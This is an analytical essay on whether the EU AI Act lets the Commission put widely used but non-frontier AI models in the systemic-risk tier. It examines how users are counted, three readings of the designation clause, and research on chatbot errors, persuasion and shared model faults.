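The total counts some people twice. If 250,000 people use both the chatbot and the travel app, and 100,000 of the IP addresses belong to registered users who used another device without logging in, the reports cover about 3.47 million different people. The total also includes the two companies' API accounts in addition to the people behind them, but two extra units do not matter. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of double counting can happen and consider its likely effect negligible, but they offer no data to support that judgement. In the Heron example, the overlap is 9% of the total.

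The reported total also leaves out other users. Suppose 400 small apps, each below the reporting threshold, have an average of 1,000 users. Those 400,000 people are counted only as 400 API users. Another 500 companies have downloaded the weights and run Heron for an average of 400 employees each, and these 200,000 people are not counted at all. If no one belongs to more than one group, about 4.07 million people used Heron that month. The reported total would fall below a trigger of four million even though the true number exceeded it.

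The annex would produce quite different numbers for the same model. If 30,000 EU businesses have an account with the developer and 150,000 have one with the cloud company, Heron passes the threshold in point (f) several times over, although only 18,000 API users were active that month. On the broadest reading of "made available", Heron passed it on the day the cloud company added the model to the catalogue. Under point (g), the developer might report six million European chatbot accounts opened since launch, or 20 million worldwide, although only 1.8 million registered users in the EU were active.

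### Why not use downloads or surveys?

Outsiders cannot see most of the figures in the Heron example, and the public data that Röttger and colleagues considered are poor substitutes. They looked at downloads and likes on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, stars and copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, social media mentions, Google searches, academic citations, forum discussions and news coverage. They rejected all of these because none gives a reasonably accurate count of the people using a specific model within a specific period. The authority also cannot restrict these data to the EU, or use them to tell when a model has fallen back below the trigger. Hugging Face and GitHub figures do not exist for closed models, and the numbers of forum posts and social media mentions are easy to inflate.

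This is a convincing argument against using such data to decide a model's status. But rejecting the data leaves a gap for models with downloadable weights, because the 500 companies that run Heron themselves would not have to report, and download figures might be the only sign that they exist. Those figures could still help the Commission decide which models to examine more closely, even if they cannot show how many people use a model.

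The paper also rejects surveys. A survey would not depend on companies' cooperation, but most people don't know which model they are using, let alone which version. They could name ChatGPT, which is a system, but not the dated version of the model behind it. Eurostat's figure of 35% has this limitation, since it covers generative AI tools in general. Even if people did know, the authority would have to question a large representative sample across the member states often, perhaps every month, because models gain and lose users quickly. Companies mostly track these numbers already, so the paper predicts that regular reporting will cost little once it is set up.

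Their scheme therefore depends on companies handing over the data, and they state that they did not examine whether the AI Act allows authorities to require this. This is a serious gap because the Act's duties for general-purpose AI models fall on the providers of those models and do not include reporting monthly user figures. Many of the organisations in the scheme would be app makers, cloud companies and employers that are not providers of the model in the Act's sense. The Commission might obtain figures for the chatbot and the API from Heron's developer, but the developer may not know how many people use Heron through the travel app or the office software. Unless the law allowed the Commission to require those figures, it would depend on the makers of the travel app and the office software to volunteer them.

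## Can reach alone put a model in the systemic-risk tier?

Even an exact count of a model's users would leave open whether the Commission may designate the model because of them. That depends on how the designation clause in Article 51(1)(b) fits with the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). Three readings are possible:

- On the cumulative reading, a model must always have high-impact capabilities, and reach can only add to them. A weaker model stays out of the tier however many people use it.
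- On the alternative reading, a large enough impact on the EU market due to reach can replace high-impact capabilities.
- On the overall-assessment reading, the Commission weighs reach together with the other criteria in Annex XIII. Wide reach can tip the decision on a borderline model but cannot decide it alone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, has not ruled on the question.

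### Why high-impact capabilities may always be necessary

Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. Reach appears only in a second requirement, that the risk have a significant impact on the Union market due to reach or harm.

Wide reach can therefore take the place of proof of harm, but the model must still have high-impact capabilities. A risk that a model without those capabilities would pose equally does not fit the definition, even if it affects half the EU's population. This is the best argument for the cumulative reading, and it rests on an article of the Act, which carries more weight than a recital.

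The definition of systemic risk seems to bear on designation, even though Article 51(1) classifies any model that meets one of its two conditions and does not separately require the model to present a systemic risk. Article 52(4), which gives the Commission its power to designate, lets it designate a model "as presenting systemic risks". A provider that later wants the designation reassessed must give new reasons why the model no longer presents such risks, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It would be odd if the Commission could ignore the definition when adding a model to the tier but had to apply it when removing one.

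The duties that follow from designation also depend on the definition of systemic risk. Article 55 requires a provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks. Suppose the Commission designated a weak but popular language model because it feared that slanted answers would influence millions of voters. If systemic risks must be specific to high-impact capabilities, slanted answers from a weak model are not a systemic risk. The provider would still have to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep its servers secure, but it would not have to mitigate the problem that led to the designation.

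Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, also conclude that high-impact capabilities are always required, although they start by asking whether such capabilities are enough to put a model in the tier. They argue that high-impact capabilities are "necessary but not sufficient", because the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, the tier would include every model among the most advanced, even one that posed no systemic risk because, for example, it had near-perfect guardrails.

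The claim that capabilities are necessary follows fairly directly from the definition, and it is the only part of the argument that matters for a widely used non-frontier model. The claim that capabilities are not sufficient is more contestable. The Commission's guidelines do not accept safeguards as a reason to take a model out of the tier, so the guardrails example does not support it.

### What does "specific" mean?

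How much the definition excludes depends on the word "specific", and Hacker and his co-authors distinguish three senses of it.

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. If this refers to the category of risk, help with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns or bioterrorism would be a systemic risk only if it came exclusively from the most advanced models. Older models already pose all of these risks to some degree, so this reading would exclude many of the dangers for which the upper tier exists.

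"Specific to high-impact capabilities" could refer to the level of risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and severity. On this reading, a risk would be specific to high-impact capabilities if that combination were significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. For example, an old model might give someone who wants to build a biological weapon a little help, and a frontier model might give much more. The extra danger would make the risk systemic. If the danger were roughly the same in both models, the risk would not be systemic, even if the danger were high.

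Or "specific" might only require that the most advanced models have the capability, even if weaker models have it too. Writing text and generating images would then qualify, and large-scale discrimination and hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) could be systemic risks.

Hacker and colleagues adopt the sense based on the level of risk. It matches the Act's definition of risk, and it matches recital 110, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities. They give three reasons for rejecting the broadest sense, which would include ordinary text generation:

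- The Code of Practice lists narrower capabilities, such as those useful for cyberattacks.
- The Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as peculiar to the most advanced models.
- Article 51 measures high-impact capabilities by benchmarks and training compute, which makes little sense for abilities that almost every model has.

The code and the guidelines are weak evidence of what the legislators meant, because neither is binding and both came after the Act. The argument from Article 51 is much stronger. If writing text were a high-impact capability, every language model would have high-impact capabilities, so the systemic-risk tier would have no lower boundary.

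They regret this result, and their reluctance makes their interpretation more credible. In their view, the Act's link between systemic risk and the most advanced models is a conceptual error, because less advanced models can also do severe damage. They cite image models behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures of others, and old AI software in banks that keeps failing. They add that a model can fall outside the definition because a competitor has released a better one, even though the first model's risks and uses have not changed.

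The sense based on the level of risk still leaves a small possibility that reach alone could put a model in the tier. Suppose a frontier model with 2 million users causes ten serious harms a year for every million users, while a somewhat weaker model with 50 million users causes two per million. The harm is five times as likely per user with the frontier model, so it could count as specific to high-impact capabilities. Yet the weaker model causes 100 harms a year in total, compared with 20 for the frontier model. The definition does not clearly settle whether a model without high-impact capabilities can present a risk of this kind.

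Reach can count only for harms that become more likely or more severe as models improve. If both models gave equally slanted political answers, the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities, so it would not be systemic under the Act even with 50 million users.

The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) are the biggest problem for the cumulative reading. If every designated model must have high-impact capabilities, "equivalent capabilities" would have been enough. The word "impact" would add nothing even if, as a defender could argue, the Commission needs the clause for models that match the frontier with fewer than 10^25 operations, whose providers have no duty to notify it. Those models would qualify because of their capabilities. The Commission doesn't need the clause for providers that break their duty to notify either, because Article 52(1) separately lets it designate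 their models.

Hacker and his co-authors read the Act as requiring the Commission to show a significant market impact in addition to high-impact capabilities. The presumption at 10,000 business users is less of a problem for this cumulative reading than it first appears, because it would help the Commission show market impact.

### An impact equivalent to what?

The alternative reading relies on words to which the cumulative reading gives no effect. Article 51(1)(b) covers a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)", which in ordinary English means that either is enough. Recital 111, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, seems to show which impact the legislators meant, since it includes the alternative "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Annex XIII(f) then provides a way to establish that impact.

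The weakness in this argument is that the comparison in Article 51(1)(b) is incomplete. An impact can be equivalent only to another impact, but point (a) sets out only capabilities. The impact that the clause once referred to was removed along with the separate ground for reach in the November 2023 draft.

The European Commission has filled the gap in two ways. Under its guidelines, it may designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities". This wording stays close to the Act, but it is hard to see how anyone could apply it to impact, because it compares an effect with an ability. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines instead compares the model's capabilities or impact with those of the most advanced models. This version makes sense, because the Commission would ask whether the model affects the EU as much as a frontier model does.

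Recital 111 offers another possible comparison, because it allows designation of a model with capabilities or an impact equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold", meaning the compute threshold. Training compute might indicate impact, though it does not measure it. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help desk for the Act, explains that compute at this level suggests a model could significantly affect the Union market through its reach or through harm. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly expect people to use more capable models more widely and rely on them more heavily. If compute is a proxy for impact, it makes sense to have a clause for models that have as much impact with less compute.

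These comparisons give the alternative reading a workable test, but they don't establish how much reach is enough, because frontier models differ enormously in how many people use them. One might have hundreds of millions of users and another only a few dozen business customers, and both would be in the tier. If a weaker model had to match only the least used frontier model, almost any successful product would run on a qualifying model, but hardly any would if it had to match the most used one.

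It is also unclear whether the impact must be of the same kind. The upper tier exists largely because of dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. A model that helps 50 million people write emails has a large impact on the market, but that impact isn't equivalent to those dangers and may even be mostly beneficial. Neither recital 111 nor Annex XIII(f) requires the market impact to be harmful, so on a strict version of the alternative reading, the Commission could designate a model simply for being a commercial success, even though a systemic risk must involve some possible harm.

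The definition in Article 3(65) remains the main obstacle to the alternative reading. Supporters could argue that Article 51(1)(b) is a special rule that overrides this definition for models the Commission designates. But the provider of a model designated for reach alone would then have to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" that, under the definition, the model could not present. Recital 111 does little to resolve this, because the sentence whose "or" supports the alternative reading also traces systemic risks to "particularly high capabilities".

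### Weighing all seven criteria

Annex XIII requires the Commission to take all seven criteria into account, rather than pick one that a model satisfies. Recital 111 calls this an "overall assessment" and lists numbers of business users and end-users among its examples, alongside the training data and the types of input and output. Recital 110 states that systemic risks increase with capabilities and with reach, which suggests that both are matters of degree and that the Commission should consider them together.

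Recital 111 also allows thresholds and benchmarks for high-impact capabilities to take into account "the number of users [the model] may affect". This too suggests that the legislators did not see capability and reach as entirely separate, even on the route that depends on capabilities.

In their proposal for counting users, Röttger and colleagues treat reach as a trigger for closer examination. They suggest using it "where appropriate, as one criterion amongst others", and conclude only that the Act foresees the possibility of taking it into account. When they discuss a model that enters the tier because of reach, they say that reach would be "in part (though not necessarily only)" the reason. This wording fits the overall-assessment reading but does not quite rule out the alternative.

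They are concerned about biased or misleading answers that any reasonably capable language model can give, and they argue that this harm does not require frontier capabilities. If they are right about the danger, that is a reason to want the alternative reading, but not evidence that the legislators enacted it.

The weak point of the overall-assessment reading is that a duty to take something into account is mainly procedural. The Commission must consider all seven criteria, but it could then decide that one outweighs the rest. The AI Act Service Desk states that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. Both belong to Annex XIII(e), which concerns capabilities, so the statement does not settle whether reach can be decisive. But if one criterion can be, the annex gives no reason to exclude reach.

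The limit on reach must therefore come from the definition of systemic risk. Supporters of the overall-assessment reading have to accept part of the argument for the cumulative reading, namely that the risk must be connected to high-impact capabilities. They can then argue that "equivalent" does not mean "identical". A model slightly behind the best ones may pose much the same kind of danger and have as large an impact because many more people use it, as with the weaker model with 50 million users and 100 serious harms a year. On this reading, reach would matter and the words "or an impact" would have a purpose, but the Commission could not designate a model whose risks had nothing to do with advanced capabilities.

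This version is plausible, but it gives providers little guidance. The Act does not specify how far a model's capabilities can fall behind the frontier and still count as nearly equivalent, or how many additional users would make up for a given shortfall.

### The Commission's guidelines

The Commission's guidelines, approved in July 2025, largely support the cumulative reading. Article 3(65) ties systemic risks to high-impact capabilities, and the guidelines paraphrase this as risks "specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission undertakes to base its enforcement on them.

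The guidelines are most explicit about providers that contest the compute presumption. Such a provider may establish that its model does not present systemic risks by showing that it lacks high-impact capabilities, because systemic risks are specific to those capabilities. The provider should submit benchmark results and is strongly advised to add other information, such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The guidelines do not mention user numbers here. If systemic risks were also treated as specific to high-impact capabilities in designation, the Commission could never designate a non-frontier model.

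But under the same guidelines, the Commission can still designate a model under Annex XIII after a successful challenge. This is hard to reconcile with a strict cumulative reading. Suppose a provider convinces the Commission that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. Because the most advanced models keep improving, the provider's model is unlikely to catch up unless someone improves it, and the guidelines already require the provider to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A later designation makes most sense if it applies a different test from the one that got the model out of the tier.

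The passage has other possible explanations. A provider can also argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but exceptionally presents no systemic risks, and the Commission might want to revisit that conclusion. Or the drafters may have wanted to preserve all of the Commission's powers. The passage shows that the Commission has not committed itself to excluding non-frontier models, but not that it thinks reach would be enough to include one.

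The Commission's earlier questions and answers supported the alternative reading more. In them, the Commission described systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", and cited Article 3(65), although that article contains no such wording. It also listed the number of users among the criteria for capturing those other models. The guidelines deserve more weight because they are later and the Commission formally approved them as its interpretation of the Act.

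The European Commission's shorter descriptions are no more consistent. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a summary on its website, equates the most advanced models with those that pose systemic risks. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* calls the upper tier the "most advanced/impactful models". The slash leaves it unclear whether impact alone is enough, so the phrase is weak support for a legal argument.

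The 2025 guidelines appear to be the latest version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose AI, but the content it describes matches the 2025 text. The AI Act Service Desk and the FAQ both state that a model may present systemic risks without meeting the compute threshold. This confirms that low compute does not prevent designation, but it does not change the position, because a model can use little compute and still match the frontier.

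### How the Court of Justice would approach the text

The Court interprets EU law by its wording, context and purpose, as it explained in *CILFIT* (1982). The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how providers should assign responsibility for risks within their companies, interprets the code in the same way. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should be read so that it remains effective.

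In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that a preamble has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the provisions it introduces. In *Deutsches Milch-Kontor* (2005), it added that a preamble cannot be used to interpret those provisions in a way clearly contrary to their wording. Recital 111 therefore cannot make reach a separate ground for designation if the articles do not.

The recital can still help the Court choose between meanings that the articles allow. Article 51(1)(b) leaves room for designation based on impact, so the recital does not contradict that clause. But it conflicts with Article 3(65) if it means that reach is enough for a model whose risks are unrelated to high-impact capabilities. The Court could avoid the conflict by treating reach as increasing a risk to which advanced capabilities also contribute. The rule on recitals counts heavily against the reading that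 reach alone is enough, but it does not prevent the Commission from giving reach some weight.

The principle of useful effect counts against the strictest form of the cumulative reading. In *Land de Sarre* (1988), the Court held that if only one possible interpretation keeps a provision effective, it should prefer that interpretation. The cumulative reading gives "or an impact" no clear function. But the principle does not require the Court to give those words the largest possible function. It would be enough if impact could decide whether a model close to the frontier is designated.

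The Act exists in 24 equally authentic languages, so the Court would not rely on the English "or" alone. *CILFIT* calls for a comparison of the language versions, and under *Bouchereau* (1977) the Court resolves differences between them by looking at the purpose and general scheme of the rules. The French and German versions do not help either side much. The French definition calls a systemic risk "spécifique aux capacités à fort impact", and the German one uses "spezifisch", so both tie the risk to capabilities as closely as the English does. Both also keep the "or" between capabilities and impact in Article 51(1)(b) and, like the English, set out no separate impact in point (a) with which a model's impact could be compared.

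The Act's general purpose is just as hard to use, because the Act aims both to promote the uptake of AI and to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. A broad designation power would serve protection, while a narrow one would spare providers of modest models the most expensive duties. The purpose of the designation clause is more helpful, since Recital 111 presents individual decisions as a complement to the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler point out that user numbers could help regulators catch the most widely used models, but that nobody can measure them before a model's release. This would be a good reason to leave user numbers out of the automatic route and let the Commission consider them in individual decisions, but it does not show that they should be sufficient on their own for designation.

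The Court can also consider a provision's origins, as it did in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013). The deletion of the separate ground for reach counts against the alternative reading, although the legislators kept the 10,000-user presumption in the annex.

Two other lines of case law would affect how the Commission could use its power. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the Court held that an authority with discretion must examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. A designation that cited user numbers and ignored the capability criteria would be easy to challenge on this ground. A provider might also invoke *Gondrand Frères* (1981), a customs case in which the Court required rules that impose charges to be clear and precise. That argument is weaker because the Commission must notify a provider of its designation before the additional duties begin, so the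 provider would learn of them before it received any fine.

### Which reading is strongest?

The overall-assessment reading is the strongest, provided that the link to high-impact capabilities in Article 3(65) limits what the weighing of the criteria can achieve. It gives the words "or an impact" a function, respects the duty to consider every criterion, and does not require the provider to mitigate risks outside the definition. The cumulative reading comes second. The clearest single provision supports it, and a court could adopt it by treating "or an impact" as a drafting error with no independent meaning. The alternative reading explains those words best, but it relies too heavily on a recital.

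If the Commission designated a model clearly behind the frontier solely because it had millions of users, the provider would probably win in court. If the model were close to the frontier and its wide use increased a danger that advanced capabilities make worse, the Commission would have a somewhat stronger argument than the provider. It is much harder to predict where the Court would draw the line between these cases, because the Act provides no measure of how close a model is to the frontier.

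An answer may take years, because a court would normally need a designation to review and enforcement has barely begun. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers only on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

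## Does wide use of a non-frontier model create risks of its own?

The legal argument about "impact" matters in practice only if a popular model can do harm that it would not do with few users. Röttger and colleagues, who proposed the monthly user count, believe it can. In their account, reach means actual use. A model's tendencies affect which facts its users see and how it frames them, which may slightly change each user's beliefs over time. Such a change hardly matters in one person, but across millions of people it might shift public opinion or reinforce a prejudice.

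They give four examples:

- A language model with a political bias might argue against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, and so win over some users.
- A model with a gender or racial bias might repeat stereotypes when it helps people with creative writing.
- A model with a cultural bias, for instance towards US norms, might gradually make societies more alike and serve less-represented groups worse.
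- A model that gives misleading answers about climate change might leave some users with misconceptions.

These harms differ from the dangers of frontier capabilities. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, one malicious user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, although experts disagree about how likely that is. Röttger and colleagues don't think reach alone could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but they consider its harms "almost certainly materialising right now". The harms also come from ordinary use, so nobody has to intend them. (Wide use can multiply deliberate misuse as well, as it did with the sexualised images people made with Grok.)

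The four examples are illustrations rather than measurements. The account holds only if popular models give biased or false answers and those answers change what people believe. The changes must also last, go mostly in one direction, and be greater than those other sources would have caused anyway.

### How often do chatbots give false or biased answers?

In May and June 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested how AI assistants answer questions about the news. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them.

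That figure overstates how often users received false information. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, and an answer with a missing or wrong reference can still be true. Significant problems with accuracy affected 20%. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because 72% had sourcing problems. How a product handles references can evidently matter as much as the quality of its model.

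The test is also more than a year old, and the products were already improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

Later tests still found many errors. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained a factual error. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and was more positive. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated facts as current or applied one UK nation's rules to the whole country. The testers chose different questions and counted different things as errors, so none of these figures is a general error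 rate for everyday use.

These tests mostly cover products from the leading companies, so frontier models clearly give false answers too. Less capable models probably give more of them. In the research that Hacker and colleagues review, hallucinations become less common as models get larger and newer. One comparison found a rate of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4, both now very old. A popular model behind the frontier may therefore mislead each user more often than a frontier model would. Its users also don't automatically benefit when frontier models improve. Euronews reports that NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, found the same false-claim rate of 37% for the French company Mistral in 2024 and 2025.

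Political bias seems to depend more on a model's developer and training data than on its capability. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal is less harmful than a false answer, but it leaves the user uninformed, which still favours the government that wants the topic avoided.

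The evidence on gender and racial bias is mixed. Hacker and his co-authors cite research in which larger models with additional training showed less explicit bias, and other research in which implicit bias grew with model size. These studies examine model outputs and do not show how much a stereotyped story affects the person who asked for it.

A popular model can have a high error rate without making people worse informed, if its users would otherwise have found something less reliable. In July 2026, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran, and compared the answers with search results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of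 search links did. For these questions, someone who switched from a search engine to a chatbot would on average have been better informed.

The AI summaries that search engines place above their links did worse than the links. They also reach people who never chose to use a chatbot, and Google's users cannot turn them off. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined 98,020 claims from Google's summaries and found that 4.1% conflicted with the pages they cited. Another 7.0% had no support in the source text that the researchers could retrieve, though some of those claims may have been true. These small percentages matter more because the summaries appear by default, but the effect on public knowledge also depends on whether readers believe the summaries.

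### Do the answers change what people think?

Chatbots can change political opinions, and even small models can be good at it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing an issue with a language model that had been instructed to argue for a particular position. The researchers measured each model's effect against a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

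One of the models was Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion parameters. Its training took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the AI Act's compute threshold. With ordinary chat training, it moved opinions by about 6 points. The researchers then had it draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect to about 9 points, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose estimated training compute was above the threshold.

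The small model achieved this with help from a version of GPT-4o, which picked the replies. Without that help, it still had about two-thirds of GPT-4o's effect. Across models with the same chat training, ten times as much training compute added only about 1.8 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, so later training can matter more than scale.

Much of a model's persuasive effect seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited the models to replies of human length and speed, the models' advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Weaker models can also write long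 replies quickly, so a model probably doesn't have to be at the frontier to be persuasive, although these experiments did not test small models.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This supports the concern about misinformation, because users cannot discount errors they do not notice.

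The models in these experiments were instructed to persuade, which is the biggest difference from the account that Röttger and colleagues give. A slight, unintended bias in a chatbot's answer to a question about rent control is much weaker than deliberate persuasion. The 2026 paper cites other research suggesting that ordinary exchanges with chatbots can shift political views, but its own results do not show how large those shifts are.

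The experiments are more relevant to deliberate influence. Hackenburg and Wagner's team points out that companies that control AI models could decide which positions the models argue for. The provider of a popular model would already have an audience, and could produce the arguments with a moderately capable model. Others could run a persuasion campaign with a small open model, but they would still have to find an audience.

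Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 points over five to ten months. But most participants had discussed an issue only briefly, whereas people may return to the same chatbot for years. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or increase it.

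### An illustration with 50 million users

The figures in this example are invented, except for the rate at which the effect fades. Suppose a non-frontier model has 50 million users in the EU and its answers are slightly biased in favour of a proposed law. Among users who discuss the law with it, support rises by one percentage point. The table starts with the simplest calculation, then adds more realistic assumptions one at a time.

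| Assumption | Calculation | Additional supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Every user discusses the law with the model | 1% of 50 million | 500,000 |
| Only one user in ten discusses it | 1% of 5 million | 50,000 |
| About 15% of the effect remains after several months | 15% of 50,000 | 7,500 |
| Half of those people would have come to support the law anyway | 50% of 7,500 | 3,750 |

The 15% comes from the 2026 follow-up, where 1.9 of 12.9 points remained. Applying it here gives only a rough estimate, because points on an opinion scale do not convert directly into numbers of supporters.

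Reach matters because differences in audience can outweigh differences in persuasiveness. Llama-3.1-8B had an effect of about 6 points without extra help, and the most persuasive version of GPT-4o had an effect of nearly 12 points, about twice as large. But one model can have thousands of times as many users as another. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that exposure varies far more than persuasiveness across digital content.

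But the final total is less than 1% of the first one, and other assumptions could change it again. Users differ in how easily they change their minds. In the 2025 experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points for all participants and 15.2 for those who initially disagreed. If most of a model's users already support the law, few are left to convert. And if the model tends to agree with whatever each user already thinks, it may push people in opposite directions, making the average effect zero even though opinions move further apart.

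People also hear about politics from friends, newspapers and other chatbots, which may correct or repeat the bias. The experiments removed much of this competition for attention. Participants were paid, and in the 2026 study they discussed a single issue for a median of 14 minutes. Both papers question whether people would often hold such demanding conversations in daily life.

The one-percentage-point effect is the weakest assumption, because none of these persuasion experiments measured the effect of an unintended bias in ordinary answers. If that effect is close to zero, the total effect will be small even across 50 million users.

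### One model behind many services

Reach among businesses creates a different risk. When many services run on the same model, the model becomes a single point of failure, because a fault in it can affect all of them at once.

Suppose an update to Heron, the invented model from the example on counting users, makes it read 3/4 as 4 March instead of 3 April. The travel app starts booking flights for the wrong day, and the office software misses deadlines. Hundreds of smaller apps that use the hosted model develop the same fault that day. A customer who switches to another app may have the same problem there. If the services had run on independent models, most would have kept working.

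Companies that run their own downloaded copy of Heron would not be affected by the faulty update. But if the original version had contained the fault, it would remain in their copies until they replaced them, because the developer cannot repair downloaded copies remotely. An outage at one host would affect only the companies that depend on it.

Hacker and colleagues call this a single-model systemic risk and give the hypothetical example of a leading language model whose biased outputs spread into hiring, lending and content moderation. Their argument rests on how models and services depend on each other, not on a documented failure. Services can reduce the risk by testing updates, adding their own checks or keeping a second model in reserve, so a shared fault does not always cause the same harm in every service.

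A model behind the frontier can easily end up in critical services if it is cheap and reliable enough for businesses to build on. The number of users is a poor measure of this danger, because a few business customers, such as suppliers of hospital software, may matter more than thousands of others.

Hiring shows how much harm may depend on whether companies share one model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated a labour market of up to 20 firms using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm ranked the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. The researchers counted the applicants who received no interview at all:

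- If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, only about 0.3% would receive no interview (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times).
- When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none.
- If all the firms used a single model that always gave the same ranking, they would interview the same people, so 75% would receive none. This follows from the design of the simulation.

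Not all of this exclusion is unfair, since some applicants may be unsuitable for the job. Random ranking avoids exclusion only by ignoring applicants' qualifications. Kim et al. also cite Peng and Garg, who argue that a shared model can benefit applicants on average, because a similar number of people would still be hired and those with several offers would have more choice. But an applicant whom the model wrongly ranks low loses the chance of a job at every firm that uses it, and applying to more of those firms does not help.

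### Different models with the same faults

In the hiring simulation, about a fifth of applicants got no interview even when firms used different models, so the reach of any one model does not explain those results. If several popular models make the same mistake, people can encounter it whichever of those models is used, even if each has only a modest share of users.

Kim and colleagues found that shared mistakes are common. They compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with higher accuracy, even when they came from different companies.

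Random choice is a weak baseline, because one wrong answer may be much more plausible than the others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that the amount of excess agreement depends on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. The percentages still show that using a different model does not guarantee a different answer, but they do not measure how alike models are in general.

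Predictions of real events gave a similar result. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 568 questions from an online forecasting site. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Averaging the three models' forecasts would remove little of their error, because the models tended to be wrong in the same direction.

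Spiro then found that the site's human forecasters had moved towards the models' views after the launch of ChatGPT, but this could be because both people and models were getting closer to the truth. The test covered only 179 questions and had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it could easily have missed a real influence. The forecasters were also unusually skilled and more accurate than any of the three models, so members of the public might rely on a chatbot much more.

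Similar models could also make writing more uniform. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, who found that different language models gave much more similar responses to creative tasks than people did. They also cite a study in which a language model's code was less varied than the code it had learned from. Both studies examined the models' own output, so they do not establish that people who use the models start to write or think alike. If people do, a writer may not avoid this by switching models.

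AI systems may fail in the same way because they share training data, a component or similar training methods. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the "component sharing hypothesis" that systems with the same underlying model or training data tend to fail the same people. A widely used dataset could therefore spread a bias further than any single popular model.

Designating one model would do little about harm from a fault that many models share. Suppose ten equally popular models give the same misleading answer about a vaccine. If one provider corrects its model, nine-tenths of the users will still get the misleading answer. Designation is better suited to cases where only one model has the fault, or where one model is so dominant that most people who encounter the fault do so while using that model. Röttger and colleagues limit their account to harm from the wide use of a specific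 model, because the AI Act regulates specific models.

### Which harms depend on reach?

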